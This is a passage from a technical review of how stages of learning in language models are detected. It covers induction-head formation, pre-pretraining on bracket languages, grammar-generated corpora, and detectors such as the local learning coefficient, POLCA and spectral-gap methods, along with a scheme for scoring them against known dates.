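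More snippets did not always help. In the smallest model, two heads scored above 0.5 without snippets. Forward snippets raised the number to three at starting probabilities of 25% and 50%, but lowered it to one at 100%.

Copying backwards needs much the same parts as copying forwards. A head can attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token and read that token's predecessor, which a previous-token head has stored there. But such heads barely developed, even in models trained on reversed snippets, and the highest score in any of the main runs was about 0.04. Adding data that a circuit would help predict therefore does not guarantee that the circuit will form. These models may have learned another way to copy backwards, or they may not have learned to do it.

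### Does the model depend on the extra heads?

Sabry and Belz tested whether the induction heads mattered by removing them and retesting the models on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten examples in the prompt. They removed the top 2% of heads in each layer, which rounds up to one head per layer in these models. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads instead. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, with the change for random heads in parentheses.

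| Training data | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| with forward snippets | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| with reversed snippets | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| with both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

The text-only models lost the most accuracy at every size. The figures for the smallest model are unreliable, because its accuracy was only 5.3% and removing random heads appeared to improve it. The largest model gives better evidence. Removing its induction heads lowered the text-only version's accuracy from 20.0% to about 16.1%, still above the 14.7% to 15.2% of the intact models trained with snippets.

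Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced heads that can stand in for one another, whereas text alone produced a few heads that the model depends on. Alternatively, the models trained with snippets may have learned less about using their heads for such tasks because they saw less text. Replacing text with forward snippets raised the loss on unseen text by about 0.17 nats in the smallest model and 0.06 in the largest. Scores on 14 standard benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point.

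The ablations show that a head's prefix-matching score does not measure how much the model's behaviour depends on that head. This matters for work on stage boundaries because, in a mixture, a head could form long before the model relies on it for text. Measuring that gap would require scoring and ablating the head at many checkpoints.

### Brackets before text

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on formal languages before training them on text, a step they call pre-pretraining. Most of their models had 160 million parameters and trained for 500 to 4,000 steps on a formal language, then for 10,000 steps on web text. Three of the four languages consist of matching brackets. In two of these, the brackets are properly nested, with one bracket type in the first language and 64 in the second. In the third, brackets may cross, so each must close but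 not in any particular order. The fourth language consists of strings followed by an exact copy.

The team also calculated how many steps of training on text each step of pre-pretraining replaces. If a model reaches a given loss after 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on text, and a model trained only on text needs 10,000, each bracket step replaces 4,000/500 = 8 text steps.

| Data before text | Example | Final loss on text (nats) | Text steps replaced per step |
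|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3.780 | – |
| nested brackets, one type | `((()))` | 3.760 | 3.0 |
| nested brackets, 64 types | `([{}])` | 3.743 | 3.6 |
| crossing brackets, 64 types | `([{])}` | 3.741 | 7.2 |
| copied strings | `123123` | 3.792 | −0.3 |
| random integers | – | 3.798 | −6.0 |
| other web text | – | 3.754 | 6.7 |

Crossing brackets helped most, and 500 steps of training on them were enough. Longer training on any of the bracket languages eventually raised the loss on text, and copied strings did not lower it at any length. In a model with 1 billion parameters, crossing brackets cut the total number of tokens needed to reach the text-only model's final loss by 33%, from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion.

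Hu and colleagues predicted that a language would help if it had hierarchical structure and if transformers could learn it in a way that generalizes to longer strings. Crossing brackets meet both conditions, because a separate running count for each type is enough to check them. Checking nested brackets of several types also requires tracking which bracket opened last. The prediction was only partly right, because nested brackets of one type also meet both conditions but helped less than nested brackets of 64 types.

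The web-text control also reduces the improvement that can be credited to brackets. In that run, the model first trained on other web text for 500 steps, with its own learning-rate warmup, and this alone gave two thirds of the improvement in loss seen with brackets. The remaining 0.013 nats is about the size of the reported uncertainty. The benefit of brackets is clearer on passages that repeat a list of words, where an induction head should be useful. Loss on the repeated list was 3.393 without pre-pretraining, 3.354 after extra web text and 3.297 after crossing brackets. Copied strings also lowered it, to 3.341, although they did not improve overall loss.

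To test whether the model reused what it had learned, the team searched for half of the attention heads that could predict crossing brackets well on their own. They then trained the whole model on text and removed the other half again. With only the heads chosen on brackets, the model predicted text and judged grammaticality better than it did with a random half or with the other half. It did not match the full model, and its accuracy fell more on word forms than on syntax and meaning. The heads that processed brackets therefore remained important for text, though they may no longer perform the same computation.

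Another control used sequences that matched the token, pair or triple frequencies of the crossing brackets but did not follow the bracket rule. All of these sequences helped less than the real brackets, so short-range statistics alone do not explain the transfer. Sequences that matched only the token frequencies helped least.

### Can the model keep the two apart?

Random tokens and brackets look nothing like English, so a model could learn to recognise them and process them with heads it doesn't use for text. The timing of learning on the synthetic data would then be a poor guide to learning from text.

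The pruning test is evidence against a complete separation, since the heads chosen on brackets were still important after training on text. But the brackets came first, and the model may have built on heads that already worked. A model trained on both kinds of data at once would have more opportunity to keep them apart. The ablations by Sabry and Belz come closer to that case. In every model trained with snippets, removing the induction heads hurt performance on the word tasks more than removing random heads did, so the induction heads were useful for more than snippets. The damage was smaller than in the text-only models, which could reflect partial separation, redundancy or the missing text. Neither study varied how closely the synthetic sequences resembled text, so neither tests the objection directly.

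### A grammar in place of text

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) generated a whole corpus from a grammar. Its documents consist of sections, paragraphs and sentences, and each sentence is an assertion (subject, verb, object) or a question (verb, subject, object). The vocabulary is reordered for each document, so a word common in one may be rare in the next. The team trained a 17-million-parameter model on this corpus and an identical model on an n-gram corpus, in which each token's probability is fixed by the last few tokens. They compared both with checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a published model trained on text.

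The comparison covered three mechanisms known from text models, namely induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect. A function vector summarizes the task shown in the prompt, and adding it to the activations on another input makes the model more likely to perform that task. The Hydra effect is the tendency of later layers to compensate when an earlier one is removed, which is one reason ablations can underestimate a head's importance.

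In the grammar-trained model, induction heads emerged sharply at about 6,000 steps, along a curve similar to OLMo's, and function vectors strengthened around then. The grammar-trained model also had a stronger Hydra effect than OLMo. The n-gram model developed none of the three. The team did not measure function vectors in OLMo, so their timing in the two models cannot be compared. The similar timing of induction heads may be a coincidence, because the models differ so much in size and training data.

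Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy in the data is necessary for induction heads, function vectors and compensation between heads. They support this with a smaller experiment in which each sequence has 16 segments. There is one hidden variable for the whole sequence and one for each segment, and the last token of a segment depends on both. In ten pairs of runs, all three mechanisms were far stronger with the sequence-wide variable than in a control without it.

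Both comparisons change more than the hierarchy. Without the sequence-wide variable, earlier segments no longer help to predict later ones, and in the n-gram corpus only the last few tokens matter. A model therefore gains little from searching the distant context, whether or not the data is hierarchical. Transformers trained on the Markov chains of Edelman and colleagues form induction heads even though the data has no derivation tree. Each sequence's transition table could count as a hidden variable above the tokens, but the claim about hierarchy would then mean only that induction heads form when the context reveals something that varies between sequences.

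The grammar makes it possible to time stages of learning that can't be timed using text. By about 4,000 steps, the model gave nearly all its probability to tokens that the grammar allows next. Distances between its internal representations came to match distances in the derivation tree only later. The match was closest in layers 5 to 10, where a probe recovered about 90% of the tree's links. This sequence agrees with the shallow-to-deep order in fixed-tree grammars. The loss curves can't confirm it, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the grammar model or the n-gram model had a plateau followed by sudden drops.

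### The order of learning in text

There is good evidence that text models learn short-range statistics first. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that the models' predictions approach overall word frequencies early in training, then bigram probabilities, and then move away from both. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended this to longer n-grams in five runs of a model with 124 million parameters. Its predictions were most similar to token frequencies at about step 1,000, then to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictions in that order. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens it generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first", and by step 10,000 most were coherent sentences.

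The order also holds across architectures. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found it in more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These included Mamba and RWKV models, which do not use a transformer's attention, so the n-gram sequence cannot be a sign of attention circuits in particular. The timing was less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later.

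This resembles the progression from unigrams to bigrams and trigrams on Markov chains, and the first two LLC stages in Hoogland and colleagues' text model. But the n-grams in these text studies are global statistics, which a model can store in its weights. The trigger-token task is therefore a closer match to these studies than Markov chains that change with every sequence.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) looked for both kinds of learning in Pythia, using synthetic sequences only as test data and sampling them from the n-gram statistics of Pythia's training corpus. The loss on unigram and bigram sequences reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 as the models learned more complex patterns, and then fell again. In the largest model, the loss on bigram sequences began to decrease over successive token positions within a sequence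 only after step 8,000, a sign that the model was using the context.

The early low point comes well before Pythia's induction heads, which form somewhere between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so global statistics come first. The later fall is weaker evidence about induction heads, because all the bigram sequences share one transition table, which the model has already largely learned. It may only need to recognise what kind of sequence it is reading, which is closer to retrieving a memorised chain than to inferring a new one.

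Stages are also less distinct in text than on Markov chains. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context could explain 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions, but only around when the influence of word frequency peaked. The fit then declined, most in the largest models, as they came to rely on other patterns. Chang and colleagues found that the average loss fell smoothly while the loss on individual tokens rose and dropped suddenly, often at similar points in all five runs.

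## How stage detectors draw their boundaries

A stage detector's boundaries depend on what it measures. Some detectors measure the loss at each checkpoint, while others measure the loss landscape around the checkpoint or the path the weights have taken. All of them turn noisy curves into a list of boundaries, which requires choices about smoothing, time scale and thresholds. The three-line fits to prefix-matching scores don't count as stage detectors, because the experimenter has to know about the induction head beforehand.

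### Slopes and plateaus of the loss

The simplest detector smooths the loss curve and calculates its slope. Stretches with a slope near zero are plateaus, and the stretches between them are drops. The experimenter still has to decide whether a boundary belongs at the start of a drop, at its steepest point or at its end.

The boundaries also depend on whether the detector measures time in steps or in log steps. Suppose the loss falls by 0.3 nats between steps 100 and 200, and by another 0.3 between steps 100,000 and 200,000. Per step, the first drop is a thousand times steeper, so a slope threshold that detects it could easily miss the second. In log time, both drops have the same average slope, 0.3/ln 2 = 0.43. But log time compresses late plateaus. A plateau from step 100 to step 1,000 has a length of ln 10 = 2.3, while one from step 100,000 to step 110,000 has a length of only 0.1, and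 smoothing may erase it.

The sharpest-bend formula that Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues applied to BERT needs no slope threshold, but it marks the start of a change when the curve rises, as a test score does, and the end when the curve falls, as a loss does. Suppose the loss is 2 until step 100, falls steadily to 1 by step 200 and then stays flat. With Δ = 100, the formula gives −1 at step 100 and +1 at step 200, so it selects step 200. Reversing the formula's sign makes it select step 100, the start of the drop.

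Varre and colleagues proved that, for in-context Markov chains, the gradient nearly vanishes at simpler predictors, which gives a theoretical reason to look for plateaus. Researchers can find a plateau without knowing the data source, but they need to know it to identify what the model has learned there. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, for example, the reference losses come from the grammar's rules.

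### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Many sudden drops in the loss at different times can add up to a smooth curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) try to recover these drops with POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). The method splits each change in the loss by training example and by direction in weight space, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways.

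The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. At regular intervals during training, the program adds the top eigenvector that is perpendicular to all the directions already collected. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the change in loss between checkpoints $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ is approximately

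$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle ,$$

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose that an example's gradient is −2 along one direction and 1 along another, and that the weights move by 0.10 and 0.05. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second raises it by 0.05. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.15, while POLCA keeps the two parts separate.

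Adding up these changes over time gives each example one curve per direction. The program discards directions in which the average loss rises, then discards examples whose loss rises within each remaining direction. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining curves and leaves outliers unassigned. The team dates each cluster's typical curve with the sharpest-bend formula, so POLCA does not produce a single list of boundaries for the whole model.

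Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. For each output digit, its position and whether it requires carrying a 1 are known exactly. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits well by position but not by carrying. In the best ordinary-loss cluster for carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best cluster. About 36% of POLCA's clusters, but none of the ordinary-loss clusters, had their sharpest bend after step 1,000, where the average loss was already flat.

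The choice of directions affects the dates more than the groups. With random directions, the best cluster was still 90% carries, but only 3% of clusters had a late bend. The comparison with ordinary loss is also somewhat uneven, because POLCA's figure is the best result from separate clusterings in up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss curves are clustered only once. POLCA needs no labels to run, but the team chose the clustering settings that worked best on the addition task, where they already knew the skills.

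In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions left after filtering had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The labelling relied on parts of speech, so it would have missed skills that can't be described in those terms.

### Measuring degeneracy around a checkpoint

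The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the region of low-loss weights around a local minimum $w^*$ shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near $w^*$ whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, this volume shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. If halving $\epsilon$ halves the volume, $\lambda$ is 1.

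A weight that changes the loss as $w^2$ contributes 1/2 to the LLC, because it can vary over a range proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ while the loss stays within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. A weight that changes the loss as $w^4$ contributes 1/4, and one with no effect contributes nothing. A loss of $w_1^2+w_2^4$ in a model with three weights therefore has an LLC of 3/4. Replacing $w_1^2$ with $100w_1^2$ makes the minimum steeper but leaves the LLC unchanged.

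Nobody can compute such volumes directly for millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC from the loss at weights sampled near the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss over $n$ training samples, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampling favours low-loss weights. If nβ is 20 and the sampled weights have an average loss 2 nats above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 40. A more degenerate checkpoint has more low-loss weights near it, so its estimate is lower.

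The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. Each chain starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\big)+\text{noise},$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on a small batch, η is the step size and the noise has variance η. The first term lowers the loss, and the second pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint with strength γ. For their two-layer text model, the team ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. They used the same batches and random noise every time, which makes the curve smoother.

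The settings need care. If the step size is too large, the estimates diverge, and if it is too small, the chains do not settle in time. If the pull is too weak, a chain can escape to a better solution elsewhere. The pull also makes the estimate depend on steepness, although the true LLC does not. For a loss of $aw^2$ in a single weight, the expected estimate is

$$\frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

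With nβ = 23 and γ = 100, this gives 0.49 for a steep direction ($a=100$), close to the correct 1/2, but only 0.16 for a shallow one ($a=1$). Raising nβ to 30 barely changes the steep value but raises the shallow one to 0.19, so changing a setting can alter the shape of an LLC curve as well as its height.

The definition also applies only to local minima, and a checkpoint saved during training is rarely at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough, but they consider the reason this works an open problem.

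### From an LLC curve to stage boundaries

The motivation for looking at the LLC comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in degenerate models. With $n$ samples, Bayesian learning favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, approximately

$$n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n .$$

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and an LLC 50 higher. With little data, the LLC term dominates and A is preferred. B becomes preferred when 0.01*n* exceeds 50 ln *n*, at about 55,000 samples. Lee and colleagues use the same theory to predict that the influence of individual training examples should peak at such transitions.

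Applying this theory to a training run is an analogy, because the theory describes what changes as the amount of data grows, not as gradient descent takes more steps. The standard example also explains only transitions in which the LLC rises. Hoogland and colleagues found stages in which it falls, and they consider fully explaining those stages an open problem.

Detectors based on the local learning coefficient (LLC) place boundaries at its plateaus, on the expectation that the LLC changes during a stage and pauses briefly between stages. On a loss curve, the plateau is usually treated as the stage itself. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which uses LLC estimates to track an agent learning to find short paths in a grid, defines its phases as plateaus of the regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible performance. Two detectors can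 therefore report different training steps for the same event.

Hoogland and colleagues find the plateaus by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points. They calculate the curve's slope against log time and mark the steps where the slope is zero. The slope crosses zero at a peak or trough but may only come close at a shoulder, so they also accept a step where the absolute slope reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

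Four choices affect the result: the spacing between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of ordinary or log time, and the tolerance. The choice of time scale matters most at shoulders. The slope against log time equals the ordinary slope multiplied by *t*, so for a given curve, a point where the slope is exactly zero stays at the same step, while a point where it is nearly zero can move or cross the tolerance. Once these choices are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgment. Because of the smoothing, it needs checkpoints from after a boundary to locate that boundary.

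In the two-layer text model, the rule gave the following stages.

| Steps | Changes the team measured |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach the bigram frequencies, to within 0.3 nats of the best possible bigram score |
| 900–6,500 | Position information starts to lower the loss, and predictions of common 3- and 4-token sequences improve |
| 6,500–8,500 | The LLC falls, and two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
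| 8,500–17,000 | Those heads continue to strengthen, two second-layer heads gain high prefix-matching scores, and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs, each with a different random seed. In three of the five, the rule divided the last stage further. The LLC estimates are noisy late in training, so the team drew no conclusions from these extra boundaries. The team also suggested that the small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens may have made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, since a smaller vocabulary makes individual bigrams more frequent.

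A one-layer model trained on the same text provides a useful control. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, its predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies and it began to use position information. The LLC gave a boundary at that step, but it also gave an earlier one that has no known cause. The one-layer model's estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, and the team did not investigate why.

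Hoogland and colleagues also applied the rule to synthetic data. Each sequence contained examples of a new random linear function, and the transformer had to predict the next output. The rule placed boundaries at about steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The first two were clearly visible in the loss. Hessian-based measures of curvature revealed only one of the four.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, show that stage boundaries can move without any change to the model. They estimated the LLC again for the same text model, using several other datasets and raising nβ from 23 to 30. On some datasets the third stage shifted from steps 6,500–8,500 to 5,500–8,000, and on others the fall in the LLC flattened out. They think the new estimation settings are a more likely cause than the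 datasets.

### Coefficients for single heads

A single LLC for the whole model can hide changes in its parts. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate refined LLCs. For an attention head, they let the noisy sampling change only that head's weights. They can also calculate the loss on a dataset other than the training data, such as computer code, to measure how much the head matters for particular patterns.

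This produces a separate curve for each of the model's 16 heads. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the functions they had identified for the heads by other means. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. When the team removed each head in turn, the one with the higher coefficient on code proved more important for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

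They also used a trained one-layer transformer as a reference, measuring how closely the two-layer model's outputs matched it. This revealed a change that was not visible in the whole-model curve. From the third stage, the coefficients measured against the reference began to fall for a group of first-layer heads and rise for second-layer heads. The team suspected that the first-layer heads were shifting from simple token patterns to supporting more complex predictions in the second layer. Tests on nested brackets supported this, showing that a second-layer head that closes brackets came to depend on those first-layer heads late in training.

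Wang and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. The trace showed the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500. It was easier to tune than the LLC, but its curves for single heads were noisier and their turning points were harder to identify. The accuracy of the LLC estimates is hard to check because nobody knows the true value for a transformer. The team trusts the ranking of the estimates more than their sizes.

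### Turning points in the path of training

Another approach is to track how the model's outputs change during training. At each checkpoint, the experimenter records all the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs as one long list of numbers. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions in which these lists vary most. Plotting the checkpoints along two of those directions shows the training run as a curve, and sharp turns in the curve are candidate boundaries.

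The experimenter can locate the turns by fitting a circle to each short piece of the trajectory and tracking the circle's centre. The centres trace a curve that has a sharp point where the trajectory stops bending more tightly and begins to straighten. The result depends on the inputs, the number of components, the smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints.

Smooth curves can also appear without any stages. A random walk in many dimensions produces regular loops when plotted along its principal components, and the first component accounts for about 61% of the variance. Hoogland and colleagues raise this problem for their model's position vectors, whose principal components formed similar loops, but the first component explained 94% of the variance by step 6,400, far more than in a random walk. It is reasonable to accept a turn in a trajectory only if it appears at the same step in several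 projections, since a turn in one plot may be an artefact of the projection.

### Gaps between the main directions of change

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, looks for boundaries in the weight updates themselves. The method takes a rolling window of about ten consecutive updates, $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_W$, and calculates the dot product of every pair. The square roots of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues, $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_W$, measure how much movement there was along each main direction. The detector then finds the largest ratio between neighbours,

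$$R=\max_j\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_{j+1}} .$$

When two updates have equal length and are at right angles, both values are the same and *R* is 1. At 60 degrees, the eigenvalues have a ratio of 1.5 to 0.5, and *R* is √3, or about 1.73. A large ratio means that a few directions dominate recent training. When the gap closes, a theorem about perturbed matrices no longer guarantees that these directions stay stable from one window to the next. Xu interprets a closing gap as a sign that progress along the affected direction will soon stall, and an opening gap as a sign that a new direction is becoming dominant. The new direction improves performance on unseen data only if movement along it also lowers the validation loss.

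The position of the gap is less objective than the formula suggests, because it depends on the definition. Xu uses both the largest ratio and the ratio that best follows the validation loss over the run. The second usually lies one place further down the list and can only be identified after the run. In small models, ratios between tiny values at the end of the list can also exceed the meaningful ones. For example, 0.28 divided by 0.14 is 2. Models trained on synthetic sources are often small enough for this to matter. Weighting each ratio by the size of its direction placed the gap in the first position in 9 of 12 grokking runs, compared with 4 of 12 without weighting.

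Setting the threshold is also difficult. Xu suggests treating a ratio as a real gap if it exceeds a threshold between 1.05 and 1.30, depending on the noise. In GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the ratio never exceeded about 1.12, so whether it counts as a gap depends on the threshold chosen. Xu also calculates that ratios this large would be extremely unlikely if all directions were equally strong, but this is a weak test for stages because training could favour some directions throughout a run without any change of stage.

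The ratio uses only a window of recent updates, so an experimenter can calculate it during training. Xu reports that the gap changed before every observed case of grokking.

### Hidden Markov models of the weights

An older method compares many training runs of the same model. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated 14 simple statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, including their overall size, mean and variance. They then put the statistics on a common scale and fitted a hidden Markov model, in which training moves between a few unseen states according to a Markov chain and each state produces statistics scattered around its own average.

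The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state, so a boundary is a step where the state changes. The main setting is the number of states, which the team chose using a criterion that rewards a good fit but penalises extra states, calculated on the held-out 20% of runs.

In 40 training runs, a transformer learning addition modulo 113 took several routes from the first state to the low-loss state. Two runs went there directly and converged after about 1,800 epochs on average, while the four that took the longest route needed about 5,450. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and spending more time in it is associated with slower convergence.

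The states do not always separate the changes that interest researchers. In the addition task, the model memorised its training examples entirely within the first state, so the method drew no boundary at this well-known transition. The method can also draw boundaries during gradual change. It divided every run of an image classifier into the same five states, although the classifier's weight statistics rose steadily. Because its states are discrete, the method has to split even a gradual drift into pieces, and the boundaries between them need not mark a change in how the network predicts.

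### Prior knowledge and cost

Most of these detectors can propose boundaries without task knowledge, but interpreting a boundary usually requires further measurements.

| Detector | Extra knowledge or reference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | None, but reference losses help identify stages | Little beyond ordinary evaluation |
| POLCA | None to run, but known skills guided its settings | Hessian eigenvectors, and gradients for each example at closely spaced checkpoints |
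| LLC of the whole model | None | Thousands of noisy gradient steps per checkpoint |
| Refined LLC | A chosen dataset or a trained reference model for some versions | A separate set of samples for each head |
| Principal components of outputs | A fixed set of inputs | One pass over those inputs per checkpoint |
| Spectral gap | None for the largest ratio; validation loss for the alternative | Storage for about ten full weight updates |
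| Hidden Markov model | None for states; test accuracy to identify detours | Dozens of complete training runs |

Estimating the LLC took far more computing time than any other part of the study by Hoogland and colleagues. Training the two-layer text model took about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while estimating its LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200. For the additional seeds, the team used fewer chains and cut estimation to about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 hours for training. Wang and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for refined coefficients grows in proportion to the number of heads but only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

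POLCA's computing requirements are harder to reduce for large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that directions requiring less computation could replace the Hessian eigenvectors with little effect on the quality of the clusters, but their own test with random directions missed nearly all the late breakthroughs. Saving fewer checkpoints would also reduce the requirements, but it would weaken the signal for clustering and make the dates less precise.

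## Detected boundaries compared with known dates

The most direct test of a stage detector would be to run it on a model trained on a synthetic source and compare the boundaries it finds with separately measured dates. The Markov chains of Edelman and colleagues would suit this well because the two drops in the loss and the plateau between them have known causes. However, searches of preprints found no study that ran the LLC or any other geometric detector on in-context Markov chains or on a grammar with several levels of rules. Wang and colleagues saved 150 checkpoints of a model trained on nested classes of tokens, but they identified its stages by looking at animated charts of the token vectors rather than by running a detector.

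The existing comparisons use other tasks, and most show only that one curve changed before another. The strength of this evidence depends on how close together the two changes were and how often such a match would occur by chance.

### Scoring a detector

Before looking at the detector's output, the experimenter should list the events, choose a criterion for each and date them. Errors are best measured in log time, because 100 steps matter at step 500 but not at step 50,000. A reported boundary $\hat t$ matches a known date $t$ if

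$$|\log_{10}\hat t-\log_{10}t|\le\tau ,$$

where τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. Each boundary can match at most one date, and the closest pairs match first. A date with a match is a hit and a date without one is a miss. A boundary without a match is a false alarm. The signed difference $\log_{10}\hat t-\log_{10}t$ gives the detector's lead (if negative) or lag for each hit.

In an invented example, the known dates are steps 1,000 and 8,000, and the detector places boundaries at steps 900, 3,000 and 9,500. τ is 0.1, which allows an error of up to a factor of 1.26 in either direction.

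| Reported boundary | Nearest known date | Difference in log10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,000 | −0.046 | hit, 10% early |
| 3,000 | 8,000 | −0.426 | false alarm |
| 9,500 | 8,000 | +0.075 | hit, 19% late |

The detector hits both dates and gives one false alarm. Counting only the hits would favour detectors that report many boundaries. If the invented run covers steps 100 to 100,000, three boundaries placed at random in log time would hit both dates about 2.5% of the time, while thirty would do so about 76% of the time. A score should therefore come with the probability that the same number of random boundaries would do as well.

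The experimenter should score each seed separately and then add the counts. Averaging the curves first can create a misleading date, because sharp drops at different steps average out to a gradual one. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta average the normalised loss over eight repetitions before finding the halfway point. This is reasonable for estimating how learning time grows with vocabulary size, but unsuitable for testing a detector. Seeds with very different onset dates are the most informative, because a detector that always reports the same step will fail on them.

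### The date depends on the criterion

Changing only the criterion that defines a known date can move the date by more than the tolerance. In the dense grammars of Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, the normalised loss falls from 1 at the start of a stage to 0 at its end. For the first stage, the time it takes to reach one half grows with vocabulary size as $V^{1.05}$, but the time it takes to reach 0.1 grows as $V^{1.45}$. A fourfold increase in vocabulary multiplies the halfway date by 4.3 and the later date by 7.5. The gap between them grows by 0.24 in log10, so a detector that matched the halfway date exactly could not stay within 0.1 of the later date. Correcting for a constant lag would not help, because the lag changes with vocabulary size.

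In text models, different measures of an induction head also give different dates. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* plots four measures for a 125-million-parameter model: the prefix-matching score, the head's direct contribution to the score of the right token, that token's average rank, and recall accuracy. All four change abruptly at about the same time, but accuracy rises slightly later than the rest. The gap can be much larger in other settings. For the two-layer model, the study's formulas give onsets of 2,800 and 9,200 steps, which differ by 0.52 in log10.

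In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) found a similar gap in models trained on eight algorithmic tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. The log-probability of the right answer crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50%. At the earlier crossing, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%, so Billa used accuracy to define when a model had acquired a task.

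The better criterion for dating an event in a test of stage detectors depends on what the detector measures. Dates based on attention or on the contents of a weight matrix suit detectors that use the weights, while dates based on predictions suit detectors that use the loss. Accepting a match with any of several dates for the same event makes a random boundary more likely to count as a hit.

### Influence between repeated tokens

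Lee and colleagues made the closest comparison between the loss landscape and a known circuit by tracking how tokens influenced one another while an induction head formed. They sampled weights around each checkpoint with noisy gradient descent, as in LLC estimation, and recorded the loss on individual tokens for every sample. Two tokens influence each other strongly if their losses rise and fall together across the samples.

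Their theory predicts that this influence can peak at a transition. Suppose a share π of the sampled weights implements one solution, $U$, and the rest implement another, $V$. If $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on token $i$ under solution $U$, the covariance between the losses on tokens $i$ and $j$ includes the term

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})\,(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}).$$

For example, an induction head might lower the loss on each of two repeated tokens from 8 nats to 1. If the samples are evenly divided between solutions with and without the head, the term is 0.25 × 7 × 7 = 12.25. If 99% have the same solution, it is only 0.49. A token on which both solutions have the same loss contributes nothing, so the peak can also be used to identify the tokens affected by the change.

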